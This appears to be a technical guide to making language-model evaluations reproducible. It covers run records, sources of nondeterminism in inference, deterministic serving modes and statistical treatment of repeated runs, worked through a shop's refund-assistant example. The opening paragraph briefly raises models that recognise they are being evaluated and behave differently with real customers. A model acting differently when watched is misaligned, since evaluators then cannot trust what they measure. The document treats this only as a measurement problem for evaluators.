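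The Network leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Writing down the settings takes almost no resources compared with tuning or repeated runs, so a complete record seems the obvious place to start. Another open question is how to measure whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated when it doesn't say so. Such a model may behave differently with real customers, and the settings in the run record wouldn't reveal this.

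### Identical settings or each model's best

Evaluators comparing several models can use identical settings for all of them or look for the settings that suit each one. In the Network's view, the grading should always be the same, while the choice of other settings depends on the aim of the evaluation.

Testing models under identical settings makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. SWE-bench has a separate ranking in which every model works in the same minimal scaffold. The Center for AI Safety also uses one scaffold for all models, instead of their developers' own, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A shared scaffold also makes the runs easier for other teams to repeat, because they have only one set-up to build.

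But the same settings can put some models at a disadvantage. Brand and Denain point out that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, so a shared scaffold may favour models optimised for its tools. On the French platform, one model needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the others. Identical settings are sometimes impossible, as when a team wants to run every model at temperature zero but Moonshot's own service doesn't allow this for Kimi in reasoning mode.

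When the question is whether a model could help someone do harm, evaluators should look for the settings under which it performs best, as the EU's code of practice requires. But they may work harder on one model than another, so that the ranking partly reflects their effort. They can limit this by giving every model the same amount of tuning, for example 20 attempts to improve the prompt on the tuning set. A commercial scaffold such as Claude Code makes the evaluation harder to repeat, because the other team needs the same version of the product. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports each result for a combination of model and agent software, so readers don't attribute the whole score to the model.

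The shop might use both approaches for different decisions. If it wants to replace only the model in its existing assistant, it should test the candidates with its current scaffold and prompt, since the chosen model will have to work with them. If it is willing to rebuild the assistant around a new model, it should tune the set-up for each candidate. To support the claim it makes to customers, it should instead test with exactly the settings of the live assistant.

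### What evaluation software settles

Teams don't have to record all of this by hand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free framework with ready-made parts for prompts, tools, conversations and grading by a language model. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.log*, it automatically saves the task's version, the identifiers of the items, the model's name and settings, the limits, the graders, the rule for combining trials and the versions of the installed software packages. It also saves the code's commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, and records whether the code had changed since that commit. If it had, the commit doesn't fully identify the code that ran, so a careful team commits its changes before the final run.

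An evaluation written in Inspect can leave settings unspecified. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation includes a complete example benchmark that takes only a few lines of code. The code specifies the questions, generates an answer and has a language model grade it, but it sets neither the grading model nor the temperature. Anyone who runs it as written relies on defaults. Defaults and bugs can also change between versions of the software. One update listed by the institute stopped long Gemini answers from ending at an output limit, so a team that upgraded could see scores rise on tasks that need long answers without changing its own code.

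The software also can't verify which model it ran. It saves the model name that the user typed, but a provider could serve a quantized copy or a different model under that name. And it doesn't check whether the rubric is any good.

### A run record for the refund assistant

A complete record of the shop's run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Final run for the claim about the refund policy; tuning used 45 other questions |
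| Items | Refund questions, version 1.0.0; all 200 used; marked against the policy of 1 October 2026 |
| Model | Snapshot of 20 August 2026 |
| Provider and precision | The developer's own service; precision not disclosed |
| System prompt | Version 7, full text attached; includes today's date |
| Chat template | Applied by the provider, not visible; the message "Hello" costs 318 input tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; answers up to 1,000 tokens, including reasoning |
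| Reasoning effort | Medium requested; reasoning tokens reported in all 200 trials |
| Scaffold and tools | Version 3.4.1; order lookup; policy search that returns the whole page |
| Sandbox | Copy of the order database, reset before each trial; 2 GB of memory guaranteed, shutdown at 6 GB; no internet; 60 seconds per trial |
| Safeguards | Fraud filter on, as in the live shop |
| Grader | Language model from another developer, snapshot of 3 July 2026, temperature 0 |
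| Rubric | Version 3, full text attached; an answer that leaves out a relevant exception is wrong |
| Scoring rule | One trial per question; correct answers divided by 200; technical failures count as wrong after three retries |
| Software | Inspect, with package list and commit attached; no uncommitted changes |
| Date | 12 October 2026, 14:00–14:25 |
| Result | 140 of 200 correct (70%); no technical failures |

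Suppose the shop leaves the reasoning effort out of the record. The buyer's engineer doesn't set it, and her software turns reasoning off by default. The assistant makes more mistakes with complicated returns and gets only 124 questions right, or 62%. She can see that something is wrong, but the record doesn't show the cause, and she may conclude that the shop exaggerated.

If the shop leaves out the rubric as well, she has to write her own, and hers accepts any answer with the right number of days. Of the 76 answers that the shop's rubric would have marked wrong, 16 give the right number of days but leave out an exception, so they now pass. Her total is 140 out of 200, or 70%, the same as the shop's. She reports that she has reproduced the result, although by the shop's rubric the assistant she tested gave 16 more wrong answers than the shop's assistant did.

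## Why identical runs give different outputs

Even with a complete run record, the buyer's engineer will get some different answers from the refund assistant, as expected at a temperature of 1.0. She could set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although greedy decoding should produce the same one every time.

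In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had given an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

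### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The total of several numbers can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum was zero.

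Three digits is close to the precision used in practice. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps slightly more than three, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps about seven.

The order of the additions can change because a server usually groups requests from different customers into a batch. It processes the batch on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many small cores. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

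Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of threads, the parallel strands of work on a GPU, which would mean that the same calculation on the same machine could give a different total each time. But Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The lab points out that a language model can generate text without any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same outputs, but other customers' requests keep changing.

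Like batch size, the GPU model and the number of GPUs can change the order of the additions, because they affect how the sums are divided up. *Vosti* (2026) adds that a server may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request, so engineers have to control the whole system and not just the arithmetic.

Usually none of this affects the text, because one token is much more probable than the others. The text can change when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same question produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

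Once two runs choose different words, the model is continuing a different text in each, and the answers can diverge. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant about a jacket from the sale, and "Returns" and "Sale" are almost equally likely as the first word. An answer that starts "Returns are possible within 30 days" may never mention the exception for sale items, while one that starts "Sale items" will probably state it at once.

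### Which tokens are at risk

Most studies of this problem compare finished texts, which can hide shifts in probability too small to change a token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the token probabilities directly. The study ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. Each test question shared the processor with one to 15 others, and the study repeated each configuration 50 times.

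Across the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each position varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the larger changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The reason is in how a model calculates probabilities. It first gives every token a raw score, called a logit. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

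*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

If rounding errors increase *d* by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 for the first token rises to about 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 rises only to about 0.991. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula makes the resulting change in probability smaller when one token is much more likely than the other.

The size of the variation was also similar for every model and processor, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If one model's benchmark score changes more between runs than another's, the likely reasons are that its top candidate tokens are nearly tied more often or that its answers are longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that evaluators could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in one run. The refund team could do this by counting near-ties, if its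 supplier provides the probabilities.

They also conclude that the effect matters when the temperature is above zero. It does alter the probabilities, but it seems to matter less in practice than they imply. If rounding moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53, about three draws in 100 come out differently, but the draw was already as unpredictable as a coin toss.

The experiments used only BF16, single GPUs and English exam questions. The results may not apply to the largest models, which run on many GPUs at once.

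### Why long reasoning makes it worse

A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, any of which could flip between runs. If one token in 10,000 flips between two runs, a 300-token answer has a 3% chance of diverging, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning have an 86% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens was often very small in reasoning models.

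Their main experiment measured how much this affects benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), and repeated these runs in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

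The differences were largest on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for the length of the answers:

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
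| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

In the first row, the standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 runs means that the best and worst runs differed by at least 20 points, or six problems, even though the model and prompt were the same.

But AIME is an extreme case, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The output lengths are also not quite comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. A test like the shop's, with 200 questions and short answers, would probably vary by a point or two.

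Yuan and colleagues compared set-ups with different numbers of GPUs and found more variation with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues, who compared repeated runs on one GPU, found more variation with larger batches. Evaluators therefore have no good reason to treat any particular batch size as safe.

### Two remedies

Yuan and colleagues propose making the rounding errors smaller. In FP32, the first reasoning model produced different texts in different set-ups for 2.2% of the 500 mathematics problems, compared with over 90% in BF16. But FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so they developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of the problems. All the calculations still take place in 32 bits, so the saving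 is mainly in memory.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab made the rounding errors the same on every run, without removing them. They rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to be batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations needed changes: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

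Attention was the hardest operation to make independent of batch size. Suppose it has to combine 1,000 earlier tokens. The usual method might split them across four cores with 250 tokens each, but with a different batch size it might use five cores with 200 each. The new method fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

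With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, the researchers had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, write 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

Batch-invariant kernels give exact repeats on one system, but a different GPU or software version can still change the result. They suit the shop's team if it runs its own model and wants to repeat Monday's run on Tuesday. FP32 doesn't guarantee exact repeats, but it made results agree much better across different GPUs, which would help an engineer at another company reproduce them.

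### Deterministic software in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving open-weight models, both have a deterministic mode based on Thinking Machines Lab's approach. Users have to turn it on.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta. The mode works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and vLLM has a separate beta for Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers have checked it on a list of models that includes several from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but not Moonshot's Kimi models. Others may work too, so a team with an unlisted model should send the same prompts in batches of different sizes and compare the answers before relying on it.

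SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes how the software's deterministic mode can also repeat random sampling. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the software calculates a fixed series of random-looking values. SGLang adds these values to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the same answer, and a different seed can give a different one. If the user doesn't supply a seed, the mode uses 42 for every request, so a team that wants five different answers to one question has to supply five different seeds.

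LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of SGLang's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Most runs took 25% to 45% longer in deterministic mode, with an average of 34% for the two faster attention kernels. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

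These figures are for systems that run everything deterministically. On a shared server, one customer's request for determinism can slow down everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second. When an eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

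Newer designs try to make outputs deterministic without losing as much speed. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens the fast way and then verifying them. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, because most standard kernels already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch's shape stays the same. It therefore pads small batches to keep the shape constant. If such methods become standard, lost speed will be a weaker objection to determinism.

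### What a customer can control

The refund assistant runs on its developer's service, so the shop can't turn on any of these modes. The shop doesn't know the batch size, the type of GPU or the software version, and any of them may change between requests. It can keep constant the dated version of the model, the full text it sends and whichever settings the service accepts.

Commercial services are taking some of those settings away. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists a seed for its older chat interface, but marks it as deprecated and says that "Determinism is not guaranteed". According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message from a model that accepts only a temperature of 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and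 Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out the temperature and two related settings, and some values cause an error. Customers of these models therefore can't follow the older advice to set the temperature to zero for greedy decoding.

Even where a seed is available, it fixes only the random numbers used to choose tokens, not the tokens' probabilities. If rounding moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53, the same random number may select a different token. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies its server configuration. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that this code may change a few times a year when the company updates its infrastructure, and that outputs should be "mostly" identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the company's own version of the service,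 describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when fingerprints match, and warns that requests that allow longer answers are generally less consistent.

A changed fingerprint is evidence that something on the server has changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. Batch size can differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. The team should still save the fingerprint with each answer, because they can't recover it later.

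A provider can change a service without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state in an entry for 3 November that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Text watermarks often work by slightly favouring some tokens over others. If Anthropic's does too, a run in December could differ from one in October even if the customer sent the same requests. A customer who checks only the model's name would miss this change.

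AI providers eventually withdraw their models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, including the dated snapshot from August 2025. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun an evaluation of that snapshot.

### Is exact determinism worth having?

Exact determinism is most useful for debugging. Suppose the assistant once tells a customer to post her jacket to an address that doesn't exist. If engineers can recreate that answer exactly, they can change one part of the system at a time until the error disappears. Otherwise they may try 50 times without seeing the error again. Thinking Machines Lab also warns against dismissing small numerical differences just because language models are random anyway. A team that expects every rerun to differ may mistake a real software bug for noise.

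Determinism also helps auditors check a claimed transcript. If a supplier publishes the weights, the software, the type of GPU, the full input and the seed, an auditor can generate the answer again and compare the two versions token by token. A match is strong evidence that the transcript is genuine. A mismatch means that something in the set-up was different, but the auditor still has to find out what. This check can help detect edited transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the supplier ran the model 20 times and published only the best answer.

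Running two versions of a system deterministically makes the comparison repeatable, but it doesn't show why their answers differ. If the shop adds one sentence to the system prompt, the model's calculations change for all 200 questions. Some answers will change because the new sentence improves them, and others because two possible next tokens were nearly tied and the new calculations reversed their order.

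The main objection is that an exact repeat adds no information about how the system behaves in general. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly. Its score in a single run will typically be within about three points of 70%. If one seed gives 74%, every repeat with that seed will also give 74%. The buyer's engineer could reproduce that score exactly without learning that another seed would have given 67%.

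A dishonest supplier could exploit this by trying many seeds and reporting only the best score, much as a team can report only the score from its best prompt. With 20 seeds, it can expect a best score of about 76%. Anyone with the same set-up could then reproduce the outputs token for token, which would make the inflated score look more trustworthy.

Another problem with greedy decoding is that it tests a system customers don't use. If the model gives the correct answer of "30" days a probability of 0.8, a fifth of the live assistant's customers get the wrong answer, but a test at temperature zero shows no errors. If the probabilities were 0.45 for the right answer and 0.55 for the wrong one, greedy decoding would always choose the wrong one and make the assistant look worse than it is.

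Seeds allow both exact repeats and varied outputs, so *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes too far when it broadly opposes deterministic inference and treats variability across outputs as essential to artificial cognition. A team that runs its own model can choose a list of seeds before it sees any results, use a different one for each trial and publish the whole list. An auditor can then recreate any single trial, and the full set of trials shows how much the answers vary.

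Deterministic mode also slows the evaluation. If each trial takes 34% longer, the computing time for 1,000 ordinary trials is enough for only about 750 deterministic ones. A team that mainly wants a precise average usually benefits more from the extra trials than from being able to recreate each one. A compromise that adds little computing time is to run the evaluation in normal mode and use deterministic mode only to investigate particular failures. The shop can't use deterministic mode on its developer's service, so it has to save every transcript as the run happens and ask each question several times.

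## How many repeats to run and how to report the spread

How many times the shop should ask each question depends on what its team wants to learn. Repeated trials show how much the score varies from run to run, and averaging them reduces the effect of that variation on the reported score. More repeats can't make up for too few questions or a faulty set-up. Laboratories have a standard way of separating these sources of error, and evaluators can apply it to benchmark scores with some care.

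### The ISO 5725 model

ISO 5725 is a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, treats each result *y* as a sum of three terms:

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

The general mean, *m*, is the average that many laboratories would get with the same method. The laboratory effect, *B*, shifts all of one laboratory's results by the same amount. The random error, *e*, takes a new value in every run. In AI evaluation, any team with its own set-up counts as a laboratory. A team whose provider cuts off long answers would have a negative *B*. The random error comes largely from the random choice of tokens. The general mean can itself be wrong, and is too high if every team uses the day-counting grader.

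If the laboratory effect and the random error are independent, their variances add up:

reproducibility variance = laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The square roots of the first and last terms are the reproducibility and repeatability standard deviations. People who compare two results need to know how large a difference chance can explain, so the standard turns each standard deviation into a limit:

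repeatability limit = 2.8 × repeatability standard deviation

reproducibility limit = 2.8 × reproducibility standard deviation

The factor comes from the standard deviation of the difference between two independent results, which is √2 × σ if each result has a standard deviation of σ. With a normal distribution, 95% of differences are smaller than 1.96 times that, or 2.77σ. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results, Part 6* (2003), whose text is identical to ISO 5725-6, rounds this to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a simple rule. Two runs by the same team will differ by more than the repeatability limit about one time in 20 by chance, so a larger difference is a reason to look for a cause but doesn't prove there is one.

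ISO wrote the series for methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. One answer marked right or wrong does not qualify, but the standard allows a value calculated from many observations. A score out of 200 changes in steps of half a percentage point, which is close enough to continuous. The limits become unreliable when the score is near 0% or 100%, because its distribution is then lopsided.

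### The refund assistant's variance

Some refund questions are harder than others. Suppose the assistant always answers 104 of the 200 questions correctly, always gets 24 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 72 right. It will get 140 right on average, or 70%.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single mark is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This has two parts:

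- The variance between items is 0.12. It measures how much the questions differ in their chance of a right answer.
- The variance within items is 0.09. A question with chance *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for each of the 72 uncertain questions and zero for the rest, and the average over all 200 is 0.09.

When the team repeats the run on the same questions, only the second part makes the score vary. The standard deviation of a single run is √(0.09/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and the repeatability limit is 5.9 points. A drop from 70% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon is therefore unremarkable. With five trials per item, the standard deviation of the average falls to √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points.

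The calculation changes if the team wants to generalise to all the refund questions that customers might ask. The 200 questions are then a sample, and a different sample might have been easier or harder. With *N* questions and *R* trials of each, the variance of the score is

(variance between items + variance within items / *R*) / *N*

More trials reduce only the second term. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split for benchmarks in general. For the shop, the score's standard error as an estimate of the wider rate falls from 3.2 points with one trial per question to 2.6 with five. Even unlimited trials would leave it at 2.4.

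Suppose the laboratory effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, although nobody has measured it for the refund questions. The reproducibility variance is then 2² + 2.1² ≈ 8.5, its square root is 2.9, and the reproducibility limit is about 8.2 points.

| Percentage points | One trial per question | Five trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on the same 200 questions | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
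| Repeatability limit | 5.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Standard error for refund questions in general | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Reproducibility limit, same questions | 8.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

A wide limit can hide a real fault. The buyer's engineer got 62% because her software had turned off reasoning, but the eight-point gap falls just within the 8.2-point limit. She and the shop would do better to run five trials per question, which would lower the limit to 6.2 points and expose the problem.

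Estimating the laboratory effect takes several laboratories. In the basic experiment in Part 2 of the ISO series, each laboratory produces the same number of results on the same samples. Suppose eight teams each run the 200 questions five times, and the variance of their eight averages is 4.9. Random error contributes 4.5/5 = 0.9 to this variance. The remaining 4.0 is the estimated variance of the laboratory effect, which gives a standard deviation of 2 points. With only eight teams, the estimate would be rough.

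The standard also has a procedure for when a team's own two runs differ too much. Suppose they score 70% and 63%, which exceeds the allowed difference of 5.9 points. If runs are cheap, the team does two more, and these score 68% and 69.5%. Four results may span up to 3.6 standard deviations, or 7.6 points. These span seven, so the team reports their mean, 67.6%. If they had spanned more than 7.6, it would have reported the median. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also recommends investigating the cause of aberrant results. For a hosted model this step is more important, because averaging makes no sense if the supplier changed the model between runs.

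### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) formalises the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the same questions) and generalised accuracy (on questions of the same kind). The refund assistant's estimate is 70% for both, but with one trial per question, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.2 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and ±6.3 for generalised accuracy.

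Many evaluators calculate one interval without deciding which kind of accuracy they mean. They divide the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 3.2 points for the shop. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this method is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For the shop's accuracy on the same 200 questions, the right figure is 2.1 points.

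The team can't calculate that 2.1 from a single run, because one right answer doesn't show whether the assistant always gets that question right or was lucky. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor." Two trials are enough for a first estimate of the variance within items, which is half the share of questions on which the two trials disagree. In the example, the assistant would give one right and one wrong answer to about half of the 72 uncertain questions. That is 36 out of 200, or 18%, so the estimated variance is 0.09.

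Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that is standard in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The model is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a population of questions. This lets the evaluator estimate how the system would do on other questions from that population.

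NIST staff compared methods of estimating accuracy on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, every method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the intervals were widest for simple averages, narrower for averages over several trials per question, and narrowest for the mixed model. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, the evidence shows that one model is better at the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, but not whether it is better at science questions of this kind.

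The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. A shop that labels some refund questions "hard" to balance its test should therefore check those labels against results.

Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate variance between items from variance within them. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins in a Table varied less across repeated runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator with spare budget should therefore write more questions for Penguins in a Table, but could usefully rerun the existing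 questions in Formal Fallacies.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, usually including one about how difficulty is distributed. The refund questions fall into three groups (always right, always wrong and uncertain), which a bell curve would describe badly. NIST points out that the method provides some ways to check its assumptions. A team without a statistician can get a valid answer from the simple formulas above, though the interval will be slightly wider.

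### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest set of repeated agent runs. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in all. The differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier are the gaps between the best and worst of ten runs, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more stable, and it changed what the researchers were measuring. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the bugs at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold.

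Developers often announce gains of two or three points on the basis of one run each, which is well within this spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. (The 2.8 here is 1.96 + 0.84 and matches the factor in ISO 5725 by coincidence.) With σ at its median of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. The shop's score varies more because it has fewer questions, so it would need 18 runs of each version to detect a two-point improvement. For a five-point improvement, three would do.

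These figures apply to a fixed benchmark. After 36 runs, an evaluator may know that one agent is a point better on these 500 bugs, but not whether it would still be ahead on another 500.

Small differences matter most in rankings. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each of these four settings three times. In 10 of 12 slices of the leaderboard (apparently the three runs of each setting), a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined. Using two runs removed about 83% of these inversions.

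The result is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a slice counted as unstable if just two nearly equal models swapped places. None of the statistically significant differences between models disappeared when the researchers went from one run to three. However, they treated the combined ranking as the truth, although it included the run they were checking and another three runs might have produced a different order. The findings support the modest conclusion that the order of two models with similar scores means little after one run.

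Averaging three runs reduced the standard error in that study by only about 5%. If run-to-run variation had been the only source of error, three independent runs would have reduced the standard error by 42%, so most of the uncertainty probably came from something the runs shared, such as the set of problems.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit directly. They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, with two different prompts and five runs of each. The website's own tests decided whether each program passed. The researchers then calculated how far repeated runs could reduce the variance of a score as an estimate for similar problems. Compared with one run, unlimited runs divide it by at most

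1 + (variance within items / variance between items)

This ceiling had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Because the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The gain is limited because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

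The ceiling depends on the benchmark and the temperature. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3, at which a model's answers vary less than at 1.0. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The refund assistant's ceiling is 1 + 0.09/0.12 = 1.75, so the shop could narrow its interval by at most 24%.

An evaluator with 99 problems and five runs may mistakenly treat the 495 results as independent observations. In the same data, this typically produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the same problems. The shop would make both errors by pooling its 1,000 trials. The pooled standard error is √(0.21/1,000), or 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 2.6 for refund questions in general and 0.95 for these 200. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of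 neighbours in the 16-model ranking were too close to separate.

Varying the type of question can matter more than repeating questions or adding similar ones. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) had four small models answer reading questions in several languages, five times each. A model's score typically varied by less than one point between repeats, but the standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. If some of the shop's customers write in Spanish, the team would learn more from 50 Spanish questions than from another 50 runs in English.

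### At least one success or success every time

An average of 70% does not show whether the same customers' questions fail every time. Two other measures do: pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* trials of an item succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* succeed.

For the refund assistant with three trials, the 104 easy questions count as successes on both measures. Each of the 72 uncertain questions has a 7/8 chance of at least one right answer and a 1/8 chance of three right answers. So pass@3 is (104 + 63)/200, or 83.5%, and pass^3 is (104 + 9)/200, or 56.5%. If every question had a 70% chance of a right answer, the average would still be 70%, but pass@3 would be 97% and pass^3 would be 34%, as in the earlier example of scoring rules.

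The right measure depends on how the outputs will be used. A programmer can have an agent write five versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@5 describes what she would get if the tests are good. A customer who gets five different answers about her refund can't tell which is right, so pass@5 is useless to her. Pass^5 is the better measure in that case because it shows how many questions the assistant would answer correctly for five customers in a row.

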